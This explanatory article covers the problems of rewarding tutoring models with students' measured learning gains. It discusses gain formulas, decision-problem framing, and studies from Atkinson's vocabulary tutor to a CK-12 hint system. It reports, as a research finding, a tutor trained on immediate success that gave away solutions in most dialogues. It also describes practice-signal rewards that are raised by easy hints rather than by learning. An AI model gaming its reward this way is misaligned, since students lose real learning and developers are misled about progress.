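# Practical obstacles to using measured learning gains as a reward for tutoring models

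## What a learning gain is and how it would train a tutor

A tutoring model is an AI model, now usually a large language model, that helps a student through problems with questions, hints and explanations. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which each attempt receives a numerical score, called a reward, and the model shifts towards behaviour that scored well. For most chatbots, the reward reflects how much people like the answers. A tutor succeeds only if the student can do more afterwards without help, so its reward could instead be the learning gain, which is the student's improvement between a test before tutoring and a test after it. Few groups have done this with real students. Tests come late and measure imprecisely, many students never take them, and a score does not show which part of the tutoring helped.

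### Tests and gains

A pre-test measures what a student can do before tutoring, and a post-test measures it again afterwards, usually with the same kinds of question but different numbers. A retention test is a post-test given days, weeks or months later to measure what the student has kept. A transfer test uses problems that differ from those covered in tutoring, to see whether the student can apply what they learned. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial of Google's teaching model LearnLM in UK classrooms, used a simple transfer test, checking whether students got the first question of the next unit right. After help from LearnLM supervised by a human tutor, 66.2% did, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone. The uncertainty range for that difference is −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points, so the true difference could be zero.

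Suppose a student, Mira, answers 8 of 20 questions correctly before tutoring and 14 afterwards. Her raw gain, post-test minus pre-test, is 6 questions. Her normalized gain is the share she gained of what she could still have gained:

(post-test − pre-test) / (maximum − pre-test) = (14 − 8) / (20 − 8) = 0.5

If she scores 11 on a matching test four weeks later, her normalized gain has fallen to 3/12, or 0.25. She has lost half of what she learned, and a developer who stopped at the first post-test would miss the loss.

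Normalized gain comes from physics teaching. Hake, in *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*, summarizes a survey of 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students, whose classes started from very different levels. A class that rises from 44% to 63% has gained 19 of a possible 56 points, a normalized gain of 0.34. Hake justified the measure empirically. Across the courses, it had no significant correlation with the pre-test average, whereas the raw gain and the post-test score both did. Normalized gain averaged 0.23 in traditional courses and 0.48 in courses built around student activity. *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (2014) discusses another common measure, effect size, alongside raw and normalized gain. Effect size divides a difference in scores by their standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the scores spread.

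Hake was comparing whole classes. *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025), a study of AI "peers" in physics lessons, points out that the formula can give misleading results for a single student. Suppose Tom gets 18 of 20 on the pre-test. If he then gets 19, his normalized gain is 0.5, the same as Mira's, though he answered only one more question correctly. If he has a bad day and gets 15, his gain is −1.5. If he had scored 20 on the pre-test, the formula would divide by zero.

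Averaging does not always help. Mira went from 8 to 14 and Tom from 18 to 15, so the mean of their normalized gains is −0.5. Averaging their scores first and then applying the formula gives +0.21. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) notes that the two methods nearly always give similar values for real classes. But a training reward usually attaches to one student at a time, so the model would receive Tom's −1.5 without it being averaged with other students' gains.

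*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) trains tutoring models on simulated students and repairs the gain measure. It divides the change in score by the room for improvement only when the score rises. When the score falls, it uses the plain difference, so Tom's bad day would count as −0.15. It also takes both scores on the transfer problem, so that a harder or easier post-test isn't mistaken for a change in the student.

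Even the repaired formula favors helping some students over others. One more correct answer adds 0.5 to Tom's normalized gain and about 0.08 to Mira's, so a tutor trained on this measure gets about six times as much reward for correcting one of a strong student's last mistakes as for correcting one of Mira's. *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial Achievement Spectrum* (2026) observes that a single class-level figure cannot describe how learning is distributed among students with different starting levels, so such a figure would not reveal that the tutor had favored strong students.

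### Teaching as a decision problem

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the rule that picks the next action. In older tutoring systems, the policy might be a small network that chooses among a handful of responses. In a language-model tutor, it is the model itself, and the action is its next message. An episode is one complete run, here a tutoring session. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase. After some episodes, an update adjusts the policy so that actions from high-reward episodes become more likely.

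*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) gives a concrete version of the update, also using simulated students. The tutor holds eight complete dialogues for each maths problem, and each dialogue gets one reward at the end. The update then compares each dialogue with the other seven. If the average reward is 0.4, everything the tutor wrote in a dialogue that earned 0.7 becomes slightly more likely, and everything it wrote in one that earned 0.1 becomes slightly less likely. The method relies on repetition because it doesn't identify which messages in a dialogue helped. Over thousands of problems, helpful messages should turn up more often in the better dialogues.

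Unlike a chess program, which has the whole board, a tutoring program has only the student's answers and must infer from them what the student knows. In mathematics, this is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The theory has an old connection with teaching. Richard Smallwood wrote a doctoral thesis on decision rules for teaching machines in 1962, and his student Edward Sondik credited it with prompting his 1971 thesis, which worked out how to plan when the state is hidden.

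Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, give a modern example. Someone tells a chatbot that they want to learn about tariffs and sanctions. An economics student and a business owner might type the same sentence and need quite different lessons, one lacking the geopolitics and the other the theory. The system breaks the topic into subtopics, some of which are prerequisites for others. The parts of the decision problem are then as follows:

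- The state is which subtopics the student has mastered, and how much successful practice they have had on each. The tutor never sees it.
- An action is the choice of a subtopic to teach next, such as trade balances.
- An observation is the student's reply, together with a running record of earlier replies.
- The reward is +10 when the student has mastered the whole topic, and −0.1 for every turn before that, so that the tutor does not dawdle.

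A student's replies are weak evidence of mastery. In the simulated student that Tio and colleagues use for training, a subtopic might need four rounds of practice. After two rounds, the student has a 50% chance of answering well, or no chance if a prerequisite is missing. One good answer doesn't show that the student has finished learning the subtopic, and a bad answer may be due to a missing prerequisite. Each message from the tutor has to both diagnose what the student knows and change it, as Macina and colleagues say of their own version of the problem.

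Tio and colleagues can give the +10 reward at the moment of mastery because their simulator stores the student's true state. A real student's mastery can't be observed directly, so some measurement has to stand in for it, and the learning gain is the obvious candidate.

### One training cycle with real students

In *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (2023), Ruan, Nie and colleagues trained a tutor on the test gains of primary-school children who were learning about volume through an illustrated story. Their set-up shows the steps in one training cycle, each of which can fail in a different way.

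1. The child takes a pre-test of eight questions. With so few, one lucky guess or one misread question shifts the score appreciably, so the starting point is already noisy.
2. The tutoring session follows. Whenever the child sends a message, the policy chooses among four kinds of response: a direct hint, a guiding prompt, general encouragement, or a smiley face. A session contains many such choices, and nothing in the record marks the ones that caused any learning.
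3. Time passes. Ruan and colleagues tested children after the activity, but a developer who cares about retention has to wait days or weeks, and the tutor meanwhile goes on teaching other students without having learned anything from this one.
4. The child takes a post-test with the same questions and new numbers. Some students never take it, and for them there is no score.
5. The system computes the reward. It pays one point for each question that the child got wrong the first time and right the second, subtracts 0.013 for every hint, adds 0.1 for every reply the child marked as helpful, and subtracts 8 if the child quit. A formula can pay for luck as well as learning: this one ignores questions that go from right to wrong, so a child who guessed on both tests would still earn a positive reward on average.
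6. The policy updates, in this study after every five children. Five noisy rewards can easily push it the wrong way, and the next children get the result.

The penalty for quitting is as large as the maximum reward from the test, and it gives the system something to learn from when the post-test is missing. But the designers chose that number, so it reflects how bad they think quitting is and is a poor measure of how much the child had learned by then.

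The eight-dialogue comparison also can't be done with real children. A simulated student can start the same problem eight times with the same knowledge, but a child who learns something in the first session starts the second knowing more. The system therefore has to compare different children who began with different knowledge.

### Why anyone wants this reward

Ratings and correct answers are much easier to collect. The trouble is that a tutor can raise both by giving the solution away.

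Learners' ratings of an AI tool may not reflect how much they learn from it. *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026) compared a general-purpose AI with a guidance-only tutor for writing software tests. Participants found the general-purpose AI more helpful, but it brought no statistically significant advantage in how much of the required behaviour their tests covered, and neither tool consistently improved their sense of what they knew. The study lasted one session and could not measure learning. *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education*, from the Technical University of Munich, comes closer to doing so. Students with AI support scored higher on programming exercises than students without it but showed no greater conceptual learning, and they associated unrestricted AI with ease and helpfulness.

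The evidence on correct answers is stronger, because it includes randomized experiments. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults fraction problems, let some of them use GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then took the AI away. The AI group got more answers right during practice, but solved 57% of the last three problems without it, against 74% in the control group. This gap may be inflated, because the rule for excluding weak participants missed some in the AI group who had simply copied answers. A second experiment, with the rule fixed, found 71% against 77%. In that experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst afterwards, solving 65%, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the AI, so this last comparison is only suggestive.

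Studies in schools show a similar pattern. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students in which a group with a GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better than the control group in practice and 17% worse in the exam that followed. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) reports on 26,811 Chinese secondary students followed over 30 months. Within six months of taking up AI, students' homework scores had risen by 18% and their monthly exam scores had fallen by 20%. The full loss on entrance exams took about two years to appear. This was not a randomized trial, and the estimates assume that the scores of users and non-users would otherwise have moved in parallel. If a tutoring model had been rewarded for these homework scores, it would have learned to do the homework for students.

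Something very similar happens in training. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues rewarded their tutor only for the simulated student's success on the problem just discussed, it gave away the solution in 89.5% of dialogues. Macina and colleagues argue that rewards for immediate helpfulness also encourage this, because they penalize a tutor for withholding an answer. The reward in the first study was itself a kind of post-test, but the student attempted the same problem again with the tutor's words still in view. A post-test is therefore a useful reward only if the student cannot pass it by copying.

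Researchers who accept all this still disagree about how to train a tutor when learning gains are so hard to collect. Some would train on real students' test gains anyway, as Ruan and colleagues did, and accept slow, noisy data in order to reward the outcome they want. Others would use signals from practice as the reward. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system on the learning site CK-12 that learns which hint to show from whether students' second attempts succeed and whether they finish the session. A third group, including Macina and colleagues, trains the tutor on simulated students and leaves tests of real people for evaluating the finished tutor.

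## The case for training on real students' test gains

A test that students take alone is the closest anyone can get to measuring whether a tutor has taught them. Substitutes, such as a second attempt at the same problem or a simulated student's score, all require a guess about how they relate to learning. Using the test score as the reward also means developers don't need a theory of good teaching. They don't have to decide in advance whether a hint works better than a worked example, or for which students, because the model can learn this from the scores. People have used test scores this way, or in a similar way, for more than fifty years, often with good results.

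### A vocabulary tutor built around next week's test

Atkinson (1972), in *Optimizing the Learning of a Second-Language Vocabulary*, taught 84 German nouns to 120 Stanford undergraduates who had never studied German. Each student worked through 336 trials in about two hours. On each trial, the screen showed 12 of the words, the student tried to translate one, and the computer typed the correct answer. Four groups of 30 differed only in how that word was chosen. A week later, everyone took a test on all 84 words, and Atkinson's stated aim was to maximize that score.

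The computer's choices rested on a simple model of memory. For a given student, each word is in one of three states:

- Permanent: the student knows the word and will keep it.
- Temporary: the student knows the word for now, but may lose it while learning others.
- Unknown: the student cannot translate the word.

A student translates a word correctly whether it is in the permanent or the temporary state, so one right answer doesn't show which of the two it is in. Studying a word can move it from unknown to temporary, or from either of these to permanent. A mistake on another word can move a temporary word back to unknown. Atkinson assumed that students would remember only the permanent words after the week, so the best way to raise the test score was to get as many words as possible into the permanent state before the session ended.

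The program could not see these states, but it could estimate their probabilities from the student's record of right and wrong answers. It then worked out, for each word on the screen, the chance that one more round of study would make it permanent:

P(temporary) × a + P(unknown) × b

Here a is the chance that study turns a temporary word into a permanent one, and b is the same chance for an unknown word. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a is 0.5 and b is 0.15. A word the student got right last time might have a 60% chance of being permanent already and a 40% chance of being temporary, so studying it has a 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 chance of making it permanent. For a word the student does not know, that chance is 0.15. The program would therefore go back to the first word, even though the student had just translated it correctly.

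This rule looks only one trial ahead. Finding the best plan would require considering every sequence of words and answers possible in the rest of the session. With 12 words to choose from and two possible results, there are 24 possibilities for one trial and about 63 trillion for ten. Atkinson found the full calculation too slow even for a large computer. Simulations with several models of this kind suggested that the one-step rule came close to the best plan, so he used it.

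| How the word was chosen | Accuracy during practice | Correct a week later |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Highest | 38% |
| By the model, treating all words as equally hard | Second | 54% |
| By the student | Third | 58% |
| By the model, with a separate difficulty for each word | Lowest | 79% |

Ranking the four methods by accuracy during practice reversed their order on the later test. A developer who had rewarded correct answers in the session would have picked random order, which taught the least. The better methods led to more mistakes because they kept returning to words the student had not mastered. This is good evidence for rewarding the later test, but it is stronger evidence against raw accuracy than against other signals from practice. The groups were practising different words, and a measure that adjusted for each word's difficulty might have ranked the methods correctly.

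Atkinson, however, used the test a week later only to evaluate his finished tutor, not to improve it. He had estimated the model's settings, five for each word and 420 in all, from a pilot group who studied the same words in random order. The result also depended on getting the model right. When the program treated all words as equally hard, its students did slightly worse than students who chose for themselves which words to study.

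A companion article, *Ingredients for a Theory of Instruction* (Atkinson, 1972), lists four things needed to work out the best way to teach something: a model of how students learn it, a list of permitted teaching actions, an objective, and a scale for comparing costs and benefits. Atkinson thought the learning models of his day were "totally inadequate" as accounts of human memory, but argued that a crude model could still serve for a narrow task. The main attraction of training directly on test scores is that it removes the need for a learning model, though the other three are still required.

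A developer who rewards learning gains has to choose whose gains to favour. Atkinson calculated how a school might divide a fixed amount of computer time among first-graders who were learning to read. Compared with equal shares, the division that maximized the class average would raise it by 15%, but would also raise the variance of the scores by about 15%, because the fast learners would move far ahead of the slow ones. When he added the condition that teaching by computer must not widen the differences between students, the predicted average rose by 8% and the variance fell by 6%, though no school had tried either plan.

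### A tutor that learned from children's scores

Ruan and colleagues did not use a model of learning. They built their tutor, which taught children about volume, before the release of ChatGPT. Educators wrote its hints and prompts beforehand, and the policy chose only which of the four kinds of response to send. The children had to measure a box, work out how many chocolates it would hold and how much they would weigh, and decide whether a boat could carry it safely.

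A small neural network made each choice based on eight numbers. Three described the child before the lesson (school grade, pre-test score and anxiety about maths), and two were the current step and the number of failed attempts at it. The other three were scores for positive feeling, negative feeling and requests for help in the child's latest message.

The reward gave one point for each corrected test question, subtracted a little for each hint, added a little for each reply marked helpful, and subtracted a lot if the student quit. If a child corrected three of the eight questions, received ten hints and marked two replies as helpful, the reward would be 3 − (10 × 0.013) + (2 × 0.1) = 3.07, nearly all of it from the test. Hints are penalized because too many may reduce learning, but it would take 77 of them to cancel one corrected question. The "helpful" button has more effect, since ten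 clicks are worth as much as one corrected question, so the model is still rewarded a little for popularity, as it would be in ordinary training.

For the main study, Ruan and colleagues recruited 339 children in grades 3 to 5 and randomly assigned 269 to the tutor and 70 to a plain version of the same maths task. After they excluded children who took a test twice, 258 and 68 remained. The average score rose from 4.87 to 5.72 out of 8 with the tutor and from 5.46 to 5.89 in the control group. The tutor group's gain was about twice as large, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

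Children who began with the lowest scores seemed to benefit most. The 41 in the tutor group who started with 0, 1 or 2 correct answers gained 2.02 on average. Some of that gain would have happened anyway, since children who score very low partly through bad luck tend to do better the second time. The fair comparison is with low scorers in the control group, and that difference was not significant in this study either. A second study tried a fixed version of the policy on 35 children from more varied and generally poorer areas. Its seven low scorers gained 2.29, significantly more than those in the control group, but the difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

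Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the control version had no story, guide or hints, and children spent about 10 minutes on it, compared with 39 minutes with the tutor. Ruan and colleagues doubt that the extra time explains the pattern, because children at every level spent longer with the tutor and only the low scorers appeared to gain. They also cite earlier work in which a story with ordinary hints brought no benefit. A third group, with the same story and a guide that chose its replies at random, would have tested the learned policy much more directly.

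The policy was also still changing when the main study ended. The design called for an update after every five children, while the results describe 28 updates with ten children each. Either way, the batches were small, and the children in them varied widely. Recruitment continued throughout the study and drew on new sources, so the average pre-test score shifted. If several children in a batch already had nearly full marks, they had little left to gain, and a policy that had looked good in the previous batch could look bad. The main study thus measured the average effect of many unfinished policies. For the second study, Ruan and colleagues used the logged data to choose a single fixed policy.

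A teacher might recognize some of the patterns in that fixed policy. The child's pre-test score and maths anxiety influenced its choices far more than anything else. Higher scorers were more likely to get direct hints, and anxious children with low scores got more guiding prompts. Nobody had programmed these preferences. The study cannot show whether they helped, but they are the kind of discovery one would hope for from training on test gains, given how little we know about what makes teaching work.

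### A shorter course for adults

Bassen, Balaji and colleagues (2020) got a clearer result with a larger group of learners. In *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, they trained a policy to choose lessons in an online linear algebra course for Amazon employees. The course took at most 90 minutes and had 12 five-minute activities, which covered three skills through videos, written explanations, worked examples and practice questions. Learners took the same six-question test at the beginning and the end. After each activity, the policy chose another one or sent the learner to the final test.

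The reward was one point for each test question that went from wrong to right, minus 0.2 for each activity. A student who corrected three questions after five activities would produce a reward of 3 − 1 = 2. An activity is therefore worth assigning only if it leads at least one student in five to get one more question right.

A policy that has learned nothing yet might send people straight to the test because that incurs the smallest penalty. To prevent this, Bassen and colleagues gave the policy one point each time it assigned an activity, then subtracted these points at the end. This left the total reward unchanged except for a constant extra point, but the early points encouraged the policy to try longer courses first. As a result, people who enrolled early did more activities than those who enrolled later, and learned about as much.

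The trial randomly assigned 95% of learners to the policy and split the rest between two comparison groups. After enrolment, the policy group had 1,830 people, 91 did all 12 activities in an order set by an instructional designer, and 66 chose their own path. The policy group gained significantly more than the fixed-order group, with fewer activities. It gained about as much as the self-directed group, also with fewer activities, and had a lower dropout rate. The self-directed group's gains may be overstated, because its less motivated members probably dropped out.

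During the trial, the average number of activities fell from about ten to about four, while learning gains stayed level. Training therefore shortened the course without increasing how much people learned, which helps busy adults but is a different benefit from better teaching. The final test also came straight after the lessons, so how much the learners retained is unknown.

The policy did this without any information about which activity taught which skill. By the end, it assigned about 0.6 fewer activities for each additional pre-test question a learner had answered correctly. It used two videos, a worked example and a practice question most often, and none of the written explanations as often. An instructional designer could take that as a hint about which materials work, although Bassen and colleagues caution that they would need more data to judge written explanations as a type. They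 could not tell whether the policy had stopped changing, even after nearly two thousand learners, and they do not recommend the method for courses without many hundreds of learners.

### Where learned policies have succeeded

By the end of 2018, researchers had run at least 41 experiments comparing a policy learned from student data with another way of choosing what students do next. In 21 of them, the learned policy beat every alternative, often by as much as 0.8 SD. In four more it helped only weaker students, and in another four it beat some alternatives but not others. Nearly all the rest found no difference. Most of these policies, like Atkinson's, came from a model of learning fitted to earlier data. The results are therefore better evidence for using such a model to plan towards a test than for training on test scores.

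Results varied widely with the kind of choice the policy had to make:

- In memorizing pairs, such as foreign words and their translations, 11 of 14 experiments succeeded.
- In learning a concept from examples, such as working out which numbers belong to a hidden category, most succeeded.
- In choosing the type of activity for fixed material, such as a worked example or a problem to solve, four of ten succeeded outright and four more helped weaker students.
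- In ordering topics that build on one another, as in a maths curriculum, no learned policy beat all the alternatives.
- Two experiments pursued other goals, namely less time per problem and more completed levels in a game. Both achieved them, but neither goal is the same as learning.

Policies succeeded more often when students were new to the material, when the model of learning drew on psychology, and when researchers had first tested the policy on several different models of a student, since a single model could easily make a policy look better than it was. Weak comparisons also contributed to the successes. Among the experiments that succeeded, at least for weaker students, 71% compared the policy only with random ordering or with other learned policies that had no record of working well. Among those that found no effect, 35% did. Success was less common in ordinary classrooms, where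 three of 15 experiments found a clear advantage and four found one for weaker students only.

In one experiment, a learned policy that used Atkinson's model of memory, with settings fitted to data, did worse than a policy that used a richer psychological model whose settings had not been fitted to data. This counts against the claim that test scores make a theory of teaching unnecessary. A policy trained on unlimited scores might discover that practice works better when it is spread out over time, but with only a few hundred scores, it helps a great deal to build that in, or at least to limit the policy to reasonable choices.

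### From four actions to open conversation

Atkinson's program chose among 12 words, Ruan and colleagues' tutor among four kinds of reply, and Bassen and colleagues' policy among 12 activities and a test. All three taught for two hours or less, and two tested people immediately afterwards. In a setting like this, the system repeats the same actions with many students, so even noisy scores can gradually show which actions tend to help.

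A language model builds each message from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words and word fragments, so two tutoring sessions will rarely contain the same message. The model has to learn what the helpful messages have in common, which takes many more sessions. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, who trained with simulated students, used eight dialogues for each problem. At that rate, a thousand problems would take 8,000 sessions, about 30 times the number of children who used the tutor in Ruan and colleagues' main study.

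Ruan and colleagues are more hopeful about finding enough students, noting that a typical American school district has more children in the three grades they studied than the roughly 400 in their two studies. That is a fair point about a policy with four actions. But their policy had not settled after 28 updates, so it gives little reason to expect that a district could supply enough scores to train a language model.

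A short search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no language-model tutor trained on real students' test scores, though several projects come close in some respects. *TeachLM* (2025) trains language models to imitate real conversations between students and tutors. The planned next step is reinforcement learning with human feedback as the reward. *Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) updates a system on the chats of real Dutch high-school students. The system chooses one of 20 sets of instructions for the language model, which is not itself retrained. The reward is another model's rating of the conversation, partly because students often skip the exercises that would have shown what they had learned.

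The system most like Atkinson's tutor comes from *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues, who tested it in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All students had the same chatbot. For half of them, a separate program chose the difficulty of the next practice problem from four levels, while the others followed a fixed order from easy to hard. The program estimated each student's mastery from their attempts at problems and their conversations with the chatbot, simulated possible sequences of problems, and picked the difficulty of the first problem in the best sequence.

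Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with the adaptive order scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam taken without AI. Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Ruan and colleagues found a similar pattern among their low scorers. The students had volunteered for the course, and The Hechinger Report notes that many were highly motivated, so the result may not carry over to students who struggle at school.

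As in Atkinson's experiment, Chung and colleagues used the exam only to evaluate their method, not to train it. They could hardly have trained on it within a single course, because their program made up to 150 choices for every student, across ten modules of about 15 problems each, and the exam produced one score per student at the end of five months.

A developer who still wants to train on test scores can make the language model's task more like these earlier ones. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors* condenses the conversation into a short description of the student and trains a policy to choose among a few high-level actions, with the long-term aim of getting students to solve the problem on their own. In such a system, a few hundred real test scores might be enough to improve the choice of action, as Ruan and colleagues tried to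 do with their four actions, but the scores would teach the model nothing about how to word a good explanation.

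## The case for rewarding signals collected during practice

Embedded assessment estimates what students know from their ordinary practice. A tutor that learns from practice gets a result every few minutes, soon after the help that may have caused it, while a tutor that learns from a final exam, such as the one in Chung and colleagues' Python course, gets a single number per student at the end. Embedded assessment also avoids the work of writing a test, finding class time for it and persuading students to take it.

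A raw practice answer is a poor measure of learning. A student can guess correctly, make a careless mistake or repeat a hint they have just been given. In Atkinson's experiment, students learned the least from the method that produced the most correct answers during practice. Embedded assessment therefore uses a statistical model to calculate the reward from the answers.

### From answers to an estimate

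The best-known model is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1994. *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) traces the idea back to Atkinson's work of 1972. The model assumes that a student either has or hasn't mastered each skill, and it keeps a running probability that they have. *pyBKT* (2021), a software library for the method, defines its four parameters, which developers estimate from earlier students' answers:

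- Prior: the probability that a student has mastered the skill before any practice.
- Learn: the probability that a student who has not mastered it does so after one more question.
- Guess: the probability of a correct answer without mastery.
- Slip: the probability of a wrong answer despite mastery.

Suppose Mira starts a new skill with a prior of 0.4, and the other parameters are 0.15 for learn, 0.2 for guess and 0.1 for slip. She answers the first question correctly. Either she had mastered the skill and did not slip (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36), or she had not mastered it and guessed (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12). The probability of mastery is the first possibility's share of the total:

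0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75

She may also have learned something from the question and the feedback, so the model adds 15% of the remaining 0.25, which brings the estimate to 0.79. A second correct answer would raise it to 0.95, a common threshold for moving a student on to the next skill. If she had got the first question wrong, the estimate would have dropped to 0.22. A developer could use the rise in the estimate as the reward, which would be 0.39 for that first correct answer.

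Item response theory, which many standardized exams use for scoring, places students and questions on one scale. In the version CK-12 uses, each question has a difficulty, a chance of guessing correctly, and a setting for how sharply it separates stronger students from weaker ones. On a typical four-option question of average difficulty, an average student has a 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5% chance of answering correctly, and a student one unit higher on the scale has a chance of about 80%. The program estimates the ability that best explains a student's answers, so seven correct answers out of ten hard questions give a higher estimate than seven out of ten easy ones. The theory usually assumes that ability stays fixed while the student is answering, whereas knowledge tracing allows for learning between questions.

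Some designers build the measurement into the task so that students don't notice it. Valerie Shute, who studies educational games, coined the term "stealth assessment" for this. The designers first decide what would count as evidence of a skill, then create situations in which players produce it. In a physics game, for example, the way a player builds a lever to lift a ball can show whether they understand how levers work. The game never stops for a quiz, and it records much more than right and wrong answers. But someone has to decide in advance what each move reveals about the player's knowledge, and training on test scores was attractive partly because it avoided that step.

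### Choosing hints for a million students

The largest study of practice signals as a reward took place on CK-12, a free learning site run by an American non-profit. When a student gets a practice question wrong, the site offers one piece of help, or sometimes none, and asks them to try again. The help can be a hint, a paragraph from the lesson, definitions of key words, the first letter of the answer or the removal of a wrong choice. Most questions have several kinds of help available, and even experts find it hard to predict which will work best.

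Between August 2022 and May 2023, Schmucker and colleagues had the site choose hints at random in six science courses, 23.8 million times for about a million students. Random choice gives every hint a similar mix of students, so a difference in results must come from the hint or from chance. The analysis kept questions with at least 100 results for each option, which left 10,210 questions and 43,355 options. For each question, a bandit algorithm then learned which option brought the highest average reward.

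CK-12's designers wanted to promote knowledge and engagement. The site could observe neither, so the team listed seven things that it could measure:

- whether the student's second attempt at the question was correct
- the student's ability, estimated by item response theory from their first attempts at all the questions in the session
- whether the student reached ten correct answers, the target for a session
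- the share of later questions that the student got right at the first attempt
- whether the student got the very next question right
- the average time the student took on later questions
- how confident the student felt at the end, on a three-point scale

The reward combined the first two:

reward = 0.4 × second attempt correct + 0.6 × estimated ability

Schmucker and colleagues compared eleven possible weightings and chose this one with the help of subject experts. The first part rewards helping the student get past the current question, and the second rewards insights that carry over to other questions.

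A biology question about proteins in cell membranes shows how immediate success and ability at the end of the session can conflict. Without help, 31% of students got it right on the second attempt. After reading a paragraph from the lesson, 77% did. After a hint that "mono-" means single or alone, 69% did, but those students finished the session with a higher average ability estimate than those who read the paragraph, 0.195 against 0.088. The combined reward is therefore higher for the hint (0.39) than for the paragraph (0.36). Two other options, a different hint and a list of definitions, led to worse results than no help.

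In preliminary experiments, Schmucker and colleagues found that, for the average question, choosing the help with the best second-attempt score raised students' ability more reliably than choosing the one with the best ability score, even though ability reflects the whole session.

Second-attempt success is a less noisy reward than ability. On the average biology question, the best and worst options differed by 0.230 in second-attempt success, which had a variance of 0.221. For ability, the difference was 0.302 and the variance 3.621. The number of students needed to detect a difference grows with the variance divided by the square of the difference, which is about 4 for second attempts and 40 for ability, so ability requires roughly ten times as many students. Even this estimate is optimistic, because with about 420 results per option, as in the biology data, six equally good hints would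 appear to differ by more than 0.2 in ability through luck alone. A system that picks the hint with the highest ability score will therefore often pick the luckiest one. Second-attempt scores contain much less luck and have a modest positive correlation with ability (0.27), so choosing by them tends to raise both.

Rewarding ability worked better where the data were good enough. For 178 of the 1,336 biology questions, the options differed significantly in their effect on ability. On these questions, a policy trained on ability reached an average ability of 0.332, compared with 0.250 for a policy trained on second attempts and 0.146 for random choice. A policy trained on the combined reward also reached 0.332, with more success on second attempts than the policy trained on ability alone.

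The final system therefore decides question by question which objective to use:

1. It finds the option with the highest combined reward and the option with the best second-attempt score.
2. It runs a one-sided Welch t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the results are equally spread out, to see whether the first option's combined reward is significantly higher than the second's.
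3. If so, it uses the first option. If not, it uses the second.

On the membrane question, the hint's lead of 0.03 in combined reward could easily be due to chance, so this rule would select the paragraph. The hint may teach better, but even data from more than 900 students per option aren't enough to establish that.

Schmucker and colleagues then tested the learned policy live in 2023, randomly assigning more than 166,000 practice sessions to either the policy or randomly chosen help.

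| Course | Second attempt correct, random → learned | Estimated ability, random → learned | Session target reached, random → learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 58.5% → 68.3% | 0.87 → 1.01 | 67.6% → 71.2% |
| Life science | 55.9% → 64.2% | 0.93 → 1.13 | 60.8% → 65.1% |
| Earth science | 59.3% → 65.8% | 0.57 → 0.72 | 44.1% → 47.6% |
| Physical science | 55.2% → 62.6% | 0.71 → 0.76 | 50.9% → 53.5% |
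| Chemistry | 54.7% → 59.2% | 0.99 → 1.08 | 58.1% → 60.4% |
| Physics | 52.8% → 56.8% | 1.14 → 1.20 | 47.5% → 48.6% |

Every figure improved, though in physics, which had the fewest sessions, the last two gains could be due to chance. The gains in ability are small, between about 0.02 and 0.08 SD. Random help is a weak baseline, since it includes the options that do harm. In a comparison on logged data, the learned policy beat always showing a paragraph by a smaller but still clear margin, with 67.3% success on second attempts against 61.5%.

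The trial shows that training on practice signals can improve those signals for new students. Without a separate test, however, it can't show how much more the students learned. The policy chose to reveal the first letter of the answer for nearly a third of the questions where students had to supply a word, and to remove a wrong option for about a quarter of multiple-choice questions. Both kinds of help make the second attempt easier without explaining much, so the improved signals may not reflect more learning.

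Schmucker and colleagues also had enough data to check whether different students needed different help. Tailoring the choice to the student significantly improved second attempts for three of 7,458 options and ability for one. Giving everyone the same good hint was usually enough on this site, though most of the questions tested recall, and tailoring may matter more for deeper problems.

### Reading mastery from code and conversations

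Basic knowledge tracing would have failed in the Python course. Students had to keep working on a problem until their code ran correctly, so they all succeeded eventually, but seldom on the first try, often because of a typing error. Chung and colleagues instead measured effort, using a language model to read the successive versions of each student's code and count only the attempts that changed its logic, not those that just fixed a typo or the spacing.

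The system describes a student in each module by three numbers: how many extra attempts they need at the start, how many they will still need after mastering the material, and how fast they learn. Each problem closes part of the gap between the starting level and the final one, and the model assumes that harder problems close more of it. Take a student who needs six attempts at a standard problem, will eventually need two, and has a learning speed of 0.3. After one problem of medium difficulty, the model expects them to need

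2 + (6 − 2) × e^(−0.3 × 2.2) ≈ 4.1 attempts

After an easy problem, the figure would be 4.8. The three numbers are unknown for a new student, so the program keeps a set of possible profiles taken from earlier students. When the student solves a problem in fewer attempts than a profile predicts, the program shifts weight from that profile to those of faster learners. The starting weights come from the student's earlier work, including how they used the chatbot. Asking what a line of code does counts as better use than asking for the answer.

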